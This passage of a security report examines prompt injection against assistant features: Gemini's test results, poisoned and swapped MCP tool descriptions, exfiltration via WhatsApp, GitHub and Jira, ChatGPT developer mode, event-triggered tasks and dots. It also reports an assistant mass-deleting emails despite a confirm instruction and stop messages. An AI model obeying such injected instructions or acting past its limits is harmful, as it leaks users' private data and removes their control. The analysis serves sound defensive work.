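| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average the rates fell by 47 percentage points. Google had included the email tool in the training but left out the calendar tool to see whether the training would carry over. It carried over against beam search, but the tree search still succeeded almost every time. Adding a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the tree search's success rate to 6.2%. Google cautioned that such a warning could be hard to use in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to share their details.

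Shi and colleagues also showed that testing a new model with old attacks can be misleading. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. If Google had tested only with those attacks, it would have greatly overestimated the new model's resistance. OpenAI's near-perfect scores on known connector attacks have the same problem.

These results cover only the model. The public versions of Gemini had extra safeguards, which would have made them harder to fool. Even so, the low cost of the attacks gives reason to doubt the lower risk ratings in the calendar study, which assume that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors. Google's tree search needed only the model's responses and about 2,000 attempts to beat Gemini 2.5 in the calendar test. The extra safeguards might make the attack far more expensive, but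 nobody has published measurements showing whether they do.

### Standing notes, research papers and feature risks

Microsoft's notes have some advantages over a separate report for every feature. Customers can always find them in the same place, and Microsoft can update them when Copilot changes. They also cover risks a security paper would leave out, such as bias and relying too much on the answers. However, they describe prompt injection in general terms and give no attack success rates, so an administrator deciding whether to enable Cowork could not use them to judge how often an attack might work.

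In its paper, Google gives figures and is frank about failure. A reader could use the calendar results to argue for requiring confirmation before Gemini changes anything. But Google wrote the paper for researchers and organised it around models. The published tests cover email and calendar tools, with no mention of windows, boilers or Zoom calls. Google released the paper within weeks of the Gemini 2.5 preview it tested, so the paper served fairly well as a security report on a new model.

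The calendar study, written by researchers outside Google, comes closest to a risk report on Gemini's features. It describes what an attacker can do through each connected service, rates the harm and suggests defences. It does not include success rates, which Google had the means to measure. Google could have run its automated attackers on the home and phone tools too, and published the results next to the list of what each tool can do.

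Microsoft has moved some way towards documenting features individually, and now publishes an *Application card* for Cowork alongside the general card for Copilot. A separate card makes sense because Cowork can send messages and run scheduled prompts, which creates risks that an assistant limited to answering questions does not have.

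## Support for the Model Context Protocol in Claude and ChatGPT

Google wrote the home and calendar tools that researchers attacked through Gemini, so it could add protections once it learned of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets anyone write a tool for an assistant, including people the assistant's maker has never dealt with. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI began adding it to ChatGPT in June 2025. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to every kind of MCP tool in September 2025, it called the feature "powerful but dangerous" in its instructions, which contain no test results.

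### How an assistant uses an MCP server

MCP divides the work between a client and a server. The client is the app a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude's desktop app, and it passes text to and from the model. The server is a program that offers tools, each of which does one job, such as looking up the weather or sending a message. A server can run on the user's own computer. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the internet.

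An MCP tool works much like one of ChatGPT's original plugins. In an example from the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools from a weather server. The server returns each tool's name, description and required input, in this case a city or zip code. The client passes the list to the model, which can then call the weather tool and use the temperature and conditions it returns.

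Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and the model receives them before anyone uses a tool. The model has to follow these descriptions to use the tools, because they explain what each tool does and what input to send it. An instruction hidden in a description therefore appears among text that the model is supposed to follow.

Few users could check all of this text. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley estimated in August 2025 that GitHub's server alone added 93 tools, whose definitions took up 55,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*). That was nearly a third of the 176,000 tokens available to a typical coding assistant.

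Many servers also need to identify the user. Remote servers often use OAuth, the system behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The client sends the user to a login page and, once the user approves, receives a token that it attaches to later calls. The client can keep this token out of the model's text. The programmer Kenton Varda called this clear handling of sign-in the protocol's big advantage, since an attacker cannot trick a model into revealing a token it never received. An attacker can still trick the model into using the token, because the client attaches it to whatever calls the model makes to that server.

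### From local servers to write actions

Before MCP, developers had to build a separate integration for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered one standard to replace these integrations. Anthropic published the specification and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and added support for local servers to Claude Desktop. On launch day, Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that Claude Desktop ran each server as a program on the user's computer and exchanged messages with it. Anthropic's announcement described the connections as secure and mentioned no risks.

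| Date | Change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Local MCP servers in Claude Desktop | All Claude plans |
| May 2025 | Remote MCP servers in Claude, under the name Integrations | Paid plans at first |
| 4 June 2025 | Custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT's deep research | Remote servers only; Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu |
| 24 July 2025 | Custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT's chat search | Pro users outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
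| September 2025 | Developer mode in ChatGPT, with write actions | A beta, for Plus and Pro users on the web |
| 31 August 2026 | Site tools in ChatGPT Work and Codex | Only in the desktop app's built-in browser |

In June 2025, OpenAI required custom connectors in ChatGPT to follow a search-and-fetch pattern. Developer mode later removed that requirement, so ChatGPT could use any tool a server offered. More recently, OpenAI added MCP events, which let a change in a connected app start a task.

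The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. On 28 July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits. Automated systems often download such kits repeatedly, so this figure gives little idea of how many people use MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day.

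In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, whose founding members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Companies with competing assistants now share a standard for connecting them to tools.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In spring 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described how a server could attack a user through its tool descriptions, a method it called tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) gives a simplified version of its example, a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also takes a "sidenote" as input, and its description contains instructions for the model to read a private settings file on the user's computer, copy the contents into the sidenote and not mention it. The tool returns the correct sum and passes the file's contents to the attacker. Apps did not normally show these descriptions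 to users.

Invariant's next demonstration used two servers. One connected a person's WhatsApp account to their assistant, and the other, which the attacker ran, offered a fact of the day. The attacker's server had no access to WhatsApp, but it later replaced its harmless description with instructions for using the WhatsApp server. The next time the model sent a WhatsApp message, it followed these instructions and sent the message to the attacker's number with the user's earlier messages attached.

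In the demonstration, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, asked the user to approve the message. But the instructions had made the model put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushed it off the edge of the window, and Cursor hid the scrollbar by default. A careful user might still have noticed the unfamiliar phone number.

Elena Cross, who wrote about MCP's weaknesses that spring, uses the term "rug pull" for changing a tool's description after the user has approved it. Honest developers also change descriptions. The programmer Steve Krouse argued in November 2025 that developers can alter an MCP server whenever they like, because the model uses the current description each time and no old code depends on the previous one. An attacker can use the same freedom by waiting for the user's approval before changing anything.

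In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, Rehberger also points out that clients discover tools at runtime. He sometimes calls MCP the "Model Control Protocol", because a server can in effect control the client through prompt injection. The name is a little too strong, since the model may ignore an instruction and the client can refuse a call or ask the user, but it fits well when the model follows the instruction and the client makes the call without asking.

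Ordinary software can prevent the rug pull. Willison recommended that clients show users each description and alert them when it changes. OpenAI's scans of published plugins serve a similar purpose, but developer-mode apps do not go through them. Users can refresh a developer-mode app to fetch new tools and descriptions, but OpenAI's instructions do not mention an alert about what has changed.

An alert would not help against a description that was malicious from the start, or against two servers that interfere with each other. Under the specification, two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves may have the same name. Clients should therefore label tools so that the model can tell them apart. This prevents mix-ups, but it would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which named the tool it targeted.

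### Hostile text from honest servers

An attacker can reach a model through an MCP server that someone else runs. In August 2025 Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on a developer who used Cursor with a server for Jira, a task-tracking program. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so anyone who can email the support desk can add text to Jira. Zenity's ticket contained encoded instructions in what looked like an error report. When the developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, the model decoded the instructions and, at least some of the time, followed them. It searched the company's code for a login token and sent it to an outside website. Zenity had given the token an invented name because models often refuse plain requests to steal keys.

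Invariant Labs had shown a similar weakness in GitHub's official MCP server in May 2025. An attacker posted an issue, usually a bug report, on a public project. When the project's owner asked an assistant to look through the open issues, the attacker's text led it to read the owner's private projects and publish details from them in the public one. The server worked as its developers intended, but the owner's login covered both public and private projects, so the model could move information between them.

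GitHub's server has a read-only mode that would have blocked this route, because publishing to a project is a write action. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported that about 17% of users had switched it on. That low share is understandable, since many people connect GitHub so that the assistant can make changes.

Cursor called the Jira attack a known issue. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. The second recommendation is hard to follow because it rules out most of the services that make MCP worth using. Jira, GitHub and email, for example, are useful mainly for what other people write in them.

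Willison argues that these weaknesses do not come from the protocol, and the WhatsApp case supports him. Even without the attacker's server, a stranger could send a WhatsApp message containing instructions that the assistant might obey. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, which predates MCP, worked in much the same way. The maintainers agree but accept that MCP makes dangerous combinations easier to assemble, because users routinely add tools from several servers to one session. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event with an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

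### Developer mode

OpenAI introduced developer mode in September 2025 with a post on its developer forum, *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*. The post described the feature as a beta that supported all MCP tools, "both read and write", and linked to the instructions. VentureBeat described a demonstration in which ChatGPT issued a refund through the payments company Stripe and then used Zapier to send a Slack message about it. Users could now do in one chat what had previously taken several programs, but a hostile instruction could also cause ChatGPT to misuse those tools.

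OpenAI opens those instructions, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, with the warning. It says the feature is for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely, and tells them to watch for prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. VentureBeat quoted almost identical wording the day after the launch, so OpenAI did not add the warning later. OpenAI's security paper for business customers has a similar warning.

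OpenAI announced ordinary connectors in its release notes without mentioning the risks. As of late October 2026, those notes had no entry for developer mode in September 2025, but anyone who followed the setup instructions would have seen the warning immediately. The instructions are a better place for the warning, since people decide whether to turn on a feature while reading how to do it.

"Wow this is dangerous," Willison wrote in the Hacker News discussion *ChatGPT Developer Mode*. He acknowledged the "plenty of warnings" but thought people would pay them little attention. He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP did not fully understand how prompt injection works or why it matters. Advice to watch for prompt injection is of little use to readers who do not know the term.

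OpenAI also added protections to ChatGPT, which by default asks for confirmation before write actions and lets users see exactly what each call will send. Users can have ChatGPT remember their approval of a tool until the conversation ends or they refresh the page, though OpenAI advises doing this only if they trust the underlying application. The WhatsApp demonstration shows how an attacker could get around that advice. A user might reasonably trust the WhatsApp server and let ChatGPT remember the approval, and a poisoned description from a second server could then redirect the messages without ChatGPT asking again.

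The confirmations have a more basic weakness, because ChatGPT relies on the server's own labels to identify which tools are write actions. MCP has had these labels since March 2025, and OpenAI requires similar ones from plugin developers. In developer mode, ChatGPT respects the read-only label and treats any tool without it as a write action. This handles missing labels cautiously but offers little protection against false ones. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and under the default setting ChatGPT would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

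The specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. OpenAI may consider a server trusted once a user adds it, and the MCP project says that most clients treat installation as a sign of trust. But OpenAI also warns users to watch for malicious servers, which are the most likely to label their tools falsely.

The warning describes what could go wrong but not how likely it is. OpenAI does not say on the page which attacks it tried against developer mode, how many succeeded or which models it tested. It also does not explain whether ChatGPT checks tool descriptions for hidden instructions, how ChatGPT responds if a tool labeled read-only appears to change something, or which risks OpenAI considered acceptable for the launch. A developer would want this information when deciding whether to connect a real Stripe account or a test account.

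OpenAI had published this kind of evidence for ChatGPT agent two months earlier. The connector scores it later published in the GPT-5.6 card may not apply to poisoned tool descriptions, because that test puts the hostile instructions in the text a tool returns. The model reads instructions in a description earlier, alongside guidance it needs to use the tool.

In OpenAI's defence, developer mode is for people who build tools, and many of them connect only servers they wrote themselves. A prompt warning may be more useful to them than a long report. OpenAI also could not test every server its users might add, but it could build a small set of hostile ones, including one with a poisoned description, one that changes its description after approval and one that mislabels its tools. It could then publish how often each attack succeeded with the default settings. The results would matter to other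 users too, because anyone with an eligible paid account can turn on developer mode.

### Who is responsible

Four groups share responsibility for the safety of an MCP connection, and none of them controls all of it.

| Group | What it controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | The rules for clients and servers | They do not run the assistants or most of the servers |
| Server developers | Tool descriptions, results and access checks | A malicious developer has no reason to follow the rules |
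| Assistant makers | What the model receives and when the user has to approve a call | They cannot review every server that users add |
| Users and administrators | Which servers to connect and which calls to approve | They often do not see the descriptions |

The Model Context Protocol specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that allow exceptions for good reasons. Server developers "must" check the data they receive, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool and clean up what they return. Assistant makers "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show users what a call will send. There "should" also always be a person who can refuse a call.

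Server developers have the strictest rules, although a malicious developer can ignore them. Assistant makers can better protect users from such a server because every call passes through their software. Willison suggested in April 2025 that they treat the "should" about human approval as a "must". It was still a "should" in the July 2026 version of the specification. One reason may be that some developers build agents to run without supervision. The maintainers report that these developers find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach.

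When the idea of tool labels first came up, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The maintainers have since written that labels cannot enforce anything or make a model resist prompt injection. They recommend network controls or sandboxing for developers who need a guarantee that a tool will not leak data. Even an accurate label describes only one tool, and the danger often comes from a combination of tools.

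Several proposals would help clients recognise such combinations. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote a proposal for labels about trust and sensitive data, based on problems in their own products. In Tim Kellogg's simpler scheme, which Willison described in November 2025, developers mark a tool red if it brings in text from strangers and blue if it can do something an attacker would want, and the agent avoids using both colours together. Kellogg had a language model label about 200 tools this way. The scheme would have flagged the GitHub attack, but it would also flag many tasks people want an assistant to do, such as replying to an email.

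The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol strengthened sign-in. A client may deal with several login services, and a malicious one could try to obtain a login code meant for another. Clients must now check which service a code came from before using it. They must also store credentials separately for each login service and never reuse them with another. These changes make it harder to steal someone's login, but they don't prevent a server from returning hostile text.

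The same version removed sessions, the protocol's way of linking one call to the next. A shopping server that needs to remember a basket now gives the model a reference, which the model includes in later calls. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains the reference can use the basket, so the maintainers advise developers to make references hard to guess and let them expire. The security company Akamai said before the release that the new version would remove several old risks, including session hijacking, but would leave server developers to build important protections themselves. Akamai sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about such gaps, but this gap is real because a developer can follow the protocol, skip the advice and leave customers exposed.

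VentureBeat compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance to developers in September 2025. It found that OpenAI focused on checking calls and confirming changes, while Anthropic focused on the protocol's design and encouraged developers to build and connect servers quickly. Each approach suited the company's role at the time, since Anthropic was promoting a standard and OpenAI was adding it to a chat app with a large audience.

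Anthropic now also lets an administrator approve a server once for the whole organisation, and employees find it connected when they first log in. Administrators can often judge a server's developer better than employees can. But as with Microsoft 365 Copilot, employees may never see a warning.

### Tools offered by websites

OpenAI added site tools on 31 August 2026. They use WebMCP, which lets a website offer its own tools to an assistant that has the page open, so the user does not have to choose a server or connect anything. A travel site, for example, might offer a tool that searches flights by date, so the model does not have to find the right boxes and buttons. ChatGPT Work and Codex can use these tools in the desktop app's built-in browser, where the user can select an arrow in the address bar to see which tools a page provides.

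Someone decides at least once whether to trust an ordinary MCP server, but ChatGPT can discover site tools on any supported page it opens, including pages the user has never visited. The website's owner writes the tool descriptions and can change them between visits. If clients treat installation as a sign of trust, they should trust a website's tools much less.

A hostile website could already hide instructions in the text of a page. Instructions in a tool description may influence the model more, because it relies on descriptions to use tools correctly, or the location may make no difference. OpenAI could test this by putting the same instruction in a page's text and in a tool description, and comparing how often the model follows it in each case.

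OpenAI says in its release note that its existing confirmations for website access and sensitive actions still apply. These should limit the damage from a tool that tries to buy something or send a message. They may offer less protection against a flight-search tool that also requests the traveller's home address and employer, since a search may not count as a sensitive action. The release note does not mention malicious tools, although OpenAI had been warning users of developer mode about malicious servers for almost a year.

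## Scheduled and event-triggered tasks

Most of the attacks on connectors worked only after the user asked ChatGPT for something. The malicious calendar invitation of September 2025, for example, took effect only when the victim told ChatGPT to check their calendar. A scheduled task removes that requirement, because ChatGPT runs a prompt the user wrote earlier, whether or not the user is there.

OpenAI built up this ability in five steps. The dates come from OpenAI's release notes.

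| Date | Change | What starts a run | What the user no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | Reminders and recurring prompts | A time the user chose | Be present |
| 25 September 2025 | Pulse | The end of the day | Write the prompt or pick the moment |
| 17 June 2026 | Monitoring tasks | Regular checks, at most once an hour | Look at the result of every run |
| 25 August 2026 | Event-triggered tasks | A new Gmail or Slack message, or activity on GitHub | Start the run, or know when it will start |
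| 29 September 2026 | MCP events | A change in an app connected through a supported plugin | The same, with more apps |

### From reminders to overnight research

The first version attracted little attention. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT’s autonomous capabilities expand with scheduled tasks and reminders* (2025) relied on other outlets because there was no known official announcement. However, OpenAI's release notes have a short entry for 14 January, which describes the feature as an early beta and links to a help page. Subscribers could ask for a reminder that their passport was about to expire, or have ChatGPT repeat a request regularly. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance*, they could schedule up to ten tasks.

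A passport reminder carries almost no risk of prompt injection, since the model works only from the user's own words. The risk is higher when a task reads new content each time it runs. Users of ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could set a finished job to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI advised on the agent's help page against open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." That advice is hard to follow in a recurring task, because the user has to write the prompt before the emails arrive.

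Pulse, a preview for Pro users, did not require a prompt. Each night ChatGPT went through the user's memory, past chats and feedback, chose topics and researched them, then delivered a set of cards in the morning. Someone planning a trip might get advice on when to book trains.

OpenAI asked for consent more carefully with Pulse than with most connectors. Pulse could read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background only if the user connected the account and also switched on "Allow proactive activity" in the app's settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*.

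OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) was less thorough about attacks. It mentioned safety checks that keep harmful content out of the cards and warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished, but it did not mention hidden instructions. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in the system card for ChatGPT agent that it was disabling memory in that product so that prompt injections could not steal data from it. Pulse required memory to be on. It only returned summaries, so it could do less damage than an agent that fills in forms, but the launch post did not explain why memory was acceptable in Pulse and too risky in ChatGPT agent.

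OpenAI announced on 17 June 2026 that it was retiring Pulse and replacing it with scheduled tasks. *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, includes a replacement prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team. The prompt has ChatGPT review the user's recent chats, saved memories, Gmail and calendar every morning at eight, and research anything timely. This combines private data, strangers' emails and web research in one unattended run, which is Willison's lethal trifecta unless other safeguards stop data from leaving.

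Anyone who pastes in this prompt has clearly agreed to have their email read. But OpenAI's current help page, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, describes no separate switch for background reading like the one in Pulse, and instead refers users to their general app permissions. When a user connects a bank account to Finances, OpenAI may also create a "Weekly finances update" that the user never asked for and has to pause or delete to stop.

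### Runs the user may never see

The monitoring tasks of June 2026 search the web and check connected apps, and notify the user only when they find something worth reporting. For someone waiting for a parcel, one message on the day it arrives is much better than 24 a day reporting no news.

The drawback is that users see nothing from most runs. If an email led the model to search for something private during one of these runs, the user might get no message that would make them suspicious. OpenAI's developer guide *Scheduled tasks* explains that users can open a task and read its run history, but few people will read the record of a parcel check.

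Monitoring tasks can also use information from earlier runs to detect what has changed. This may let a hostile sentence that the model read on Monday influence what it does on Tuesday, much as a planted memory does. OpenAI could limit this by passing on only a few fixed details, such as the parcel's last known status, but its help page does not describe what is passed on.

The user still decided how often these tasks ran. IT Brief New Zealand reported in June that they checked periodically and did not support webhooks, which are messages that one service sends to another as soon as something happens. A task therefore would not read an attacker's email until its next check.

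### When someone else starts the run

OpenAI added webhooks ten weeks later, on 25 August. They let a Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code) start a task in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's examples are summarising an email that announces registration has opened and drafting next steps after a client gives feedback in Slack.

The user still chooses the type of event, writes the instructions and can filter Gmail messages by sender or subject. But whoever sends the email now decides when the model runs and supplies the text it reads first. An attacker can send an email at three in the morning and, if it fails, send a different one ten minutes later.

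Exposure to text from strangers differs between the three services. Strangers can write to almost any Gmail address. Users have to add ChatGPT to each Slack channel they want it to monitor, and most people posting there will be colleagues. On GitHub, strangers can propose changes to public projects, so a task that reviews each proposal would regularly read their text.

MCP events, announced on 29 September alongside OpenAI's always-on agents (dots), also let supported plugins start tasks. Google's systems report when a Gmail message arrives, but a server run by the plugin's developer can report an MCP event. Someone who took over that server might be able to report changes that never happened and start runs at will. OpenAI's review of plugins makes this less likely, and the connected account must have access to the event and to any information the task uses. The release note does not cover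 false events.

Shared tasks, also released on 25 August, are another way for outsiders' text to reach the model. Anyone with the link can read a task's instructions and schedule their own copy, which uses their own apps. OpenAI warns people who share a task not to put passwords or health details in it. It tells recipients to review the instructions, but does not warn them that a stranger might have written the task to misuse their data. The model receives a copied task's instructions as the user's own request, so it has no reason to treat them as untrusted.

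### A stranger's email, step by step

Suppose a freelance translator sets up a task in ChatGPT Work. Whenever an email arrives with "quote" in the subject line, ChatGPT should search the inbox for similar jobs and draft a reply with a price.

A stranger emails a translator to ask for a quote on a 40-page manual. The email says the company's purchasing team compares suppliers, and asks the translator to list what the last three clients paid, with their names. It contains no hidden white text or command to ignore previous instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which tricks people with a plausible story.

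The table shows where ChatGPT would stop for approval if the translator had kept the default permission, "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's published rules do not settle every step, so some entries are inferences.

| Step | Does ChatGPT ask first? |
|---|---|
| The email arrives and starts the run | No, because the translator approved the trigger when creating the task |
| The model reads the email | No |
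| The model searches the inbox for earlier jobs | Probably not, since searching changes nothing |
| The model writes a reply in the chat | No |
| ChatGPT saves the reply as a draft in Gmail | Possibly, since this changes data outside the chat |
| The model opens a web address from the email | Probably not, so other safeguards would have to stop a leak |
| ChatGPT sends the reply | Normally yes, and the task pauses until the translator responds |

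ChatGPT asks for approval after the model has collected the confidential prices and put them in a polite email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action. A translator who reads the whole draft will notice three clients' names and delete them, but one who has approved 30 good drafts that month may miss them.

Stricter settings help in some cases. "Always ask" should pause the inbox search, although it would also interrupt the task for every honest customer. Users can set permissions for individual connected accounts, so the translator could use strict settings for a work mailbox and looser ones for another. Under the most permissive setting, the assistant could send the reply while the translator was asleep.

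Filtering by sender would block the attack unless someone had broken into a known client's account. It would also make the task useless, since the translator set it up to answer strangers. A subject filter would offer little protection because the attacker writes the subject line.

### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI limits how many tasks can be active and how often they run.

| | Limit |
|---|---|
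| Active tasks | 3 on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, 15 on Pro and Enterprise |
| Recurring tasks | Once a day on Free, up to once an hour on eligible paid plans |
| Event-triggered runs | 30 an hour and 720 a day, across all of a user's event-triggered tasks |
| Event-triggered tasks | Not available on Free and Go |
| Inactive tasks | ChatGPT may pause them automatically |

The daily limit on event-triggered runs has no additional effect, because the hourly limit of 30 already caps them at 720 a day. A Pro user with 15 hourly tasks would have 360 scheduled runs a day, so emails from outsiders could trigger twice as many runs as the user could schedule.

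These caps are probably mainly for controlling costs, and they do little to stop a patient attacker. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent runs, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 720. Real attempts would not be fully independent, ChatGPT may group several events into one run, and hundreds of strange emails would attract attention. Still, the calculation shows why Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Before event triggers, an attacker usually got another attempt only when the victim used the model again.

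Other restrictions do more for safety. Event-triggered tasks cannot use ChatGPT Health or Finances as sources, which should keep a stranger's email from starting a run that reads medical records or bank data. Ordinary scheduled tasks can use both. Administrators of Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces must allow event triggers before members can create them. OpenAI also tells healthcare customers not to use these tasks for patients' protected health information, and does not offer them in FedRAMP workspaces.

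Plus and Pro users have no administrator to make that decision for them. They can start using the feature by connecting an account and describing what they want.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's release notes on scheduled tasks, its Pulse launch post and its current help page include no test results for tasks that run unattended. They mention pauses for approval, but not how well the pauses work or how often a hostile email changes what a task does.

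The closest evidence is in the ChatGPT agent card of July 2025, which covers an agent that OpenAI expected people to supervise. When the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account, "watch mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI listed watch mode as a defence against both prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. The card describes watch mode only for the browser, so a recurring task that read Gmail through a connector may not have triggered it.

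The agent also had to ask before taking certain actions, and it did so in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions. If event-triggered tasks do as well, ChatGPT will almost never send the translator's reply without asking. However, the test measured only whether the agent asked, so it doesn't show whether the translator would spot the problem in the draft.

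Thirteen months later, OpenAI presented the user's absence as an advantage. On 25 August 2026, the day it introduced event triggers, it announced that ChatGPT Work's browser could complete tasks on websites where the user had signed in, and that people could "step away while it keeps working". Sessions may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would always ask before making a payment or reservation, but did not mention watch mode. It had written in the 2025 card that it might revisit that protection. It may have had good evidence for doing so, but the release note doesn't include any.

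The connector scores in OpenAI's model cards probably hold for a single run whether or not anyone is watching, but they do not measure what happens when an attacker can start many runs, or when a monitoring task carries information from one run to the next. OpenAI could test this by setting up mailboxes with typical tasks, sending them hostile emails for a week, and counting how often private data reached a draft or left the system.

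### Other assistants and the evidence of harm

Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can also run prompts on a schedule. In Google's 2025 tests of Gemini, the email attacks began when the simulated user asked for a summary of their last email. These attacks would be well suited to scheduled prompts, because a morning briefing runs much the same request every day without the user typing it.

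Anthropic has tested whether software can replace human approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that lets the agent continue without asking about every step and blocks actions that look dangerous. Willison describes a study that replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

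Most people at the keyboard approved the dangerous command, which weakens the argument that a user's absence makes an agent much less safe. It also gives less reason to trust the pause at the end of the translator's task. But the testers were working through a series of requests, and someone who opens a single draft over breakfast may read it more carefully.

Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and pointed out that a malicious software package could still contain instructions for the agent to run a harmless-looking command. The evaluation covered coding. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork could contact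 only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service.

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork in May is even closer to a scheduled task. Copilot sent emails to the user's own inbox without approval, as most people would want it to do with a daily report. These emails could contain outside images, and when the user opened an email, loading the images could send the attacker links to the user's files.

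The best-known accident involved OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched from a phone as it deleted emails in bulk. Messages asking what it was doing did not stop it, and the user had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved. The instruction to confirm was a sentence in the conversation, which a model can fail to follow, whereas ChatGPT's app permissions are settings that software can enforce. The case also shows that an unattended assistant needs a remote stop button. ChatGPT users can pause a task from the Scheduled page, but OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether this also stops a run in progress.

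There is little evidence of actual harm. The attacks on the two Cowork agents were demonstrations, the OpenClaw deletion was a mistake, and none of the three involved a ChatGPT task. However, event-triggered tasks had been available for only about three months by early December 2026, and a successful theft might leave only an odd entry in a run history that nobody reads.

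## Dots: an always-on agent released with a safety post

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 as agents inside ChatGPT that combine memory, connected apps and a web browser, and keep working while the user is away. Unlike an event-triggered task, which follows a prompt the user wrote, a dot starts from a goal and works out the steps itself. On the day of the launch, OpenAI also published a post about the safety of dots, which few of ChatGPT's earlier features had.

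### What a dot does

A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot has its own cloud computer, keeps working between conversations and brings back results for review. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a hands-on review of the launch, compares dots with OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted a user's email in bulk.

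*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's test of a dot for Platformer. The dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped fill out a document for an insurance broker by finding the company's lease, researching city websites and checking budget files. After limited testing, Newton was more impressed with dots than with the other agents he had tried.

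The insurance document shows why Willison's lethal trifecta is so hard to avoid in an agent like this. The job required the dot to read private files and public web pages and to produce something meant for an outsider. An attacker who controlled one of those pages might have been able to influence an agent with access to the company's lease and budget.

A dot also makes more decisions than a scheduled task. A daily inbox summary involves one kind of action, which the user approved by asking for it. When someone asks a dot to sort out their insurance, they approve a result, and may not learn which files and websites the dot used unless they look.

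### Who got dots, and where OpenAI withheld them

| Date | Change | Who got it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 and over | Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK excluded; Enterprise access is a beta, off by default |
| 28 October 2026 | Texting a dot | Pro users in the US | A beta |
| 2 December 2026 | Dots for Plus, and signing in to websites with saved logins | Plus users aged 18 and over | "Supported regions" and "supported websites" only |

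OpenAI gave no reason in its release note for leaving out Pro users in Europe. It had also held back or delayed several memory features there. The exclusion mentions only Pro, so it is unclear whether a Business Premium customer in Germany could create a dot.

According to the September entry, work done by dots did not count towards users' plan allowances for the first month, which encouraged people to use dots heavily from the start.

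By December, OpenAI's documents were inconsistent about where dots were available. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article from a security news site, points out that the release note offered dots to Plus users "in supported regions" while the announcement said "worldwide". OpenAI had also not published a list of the supported websites.

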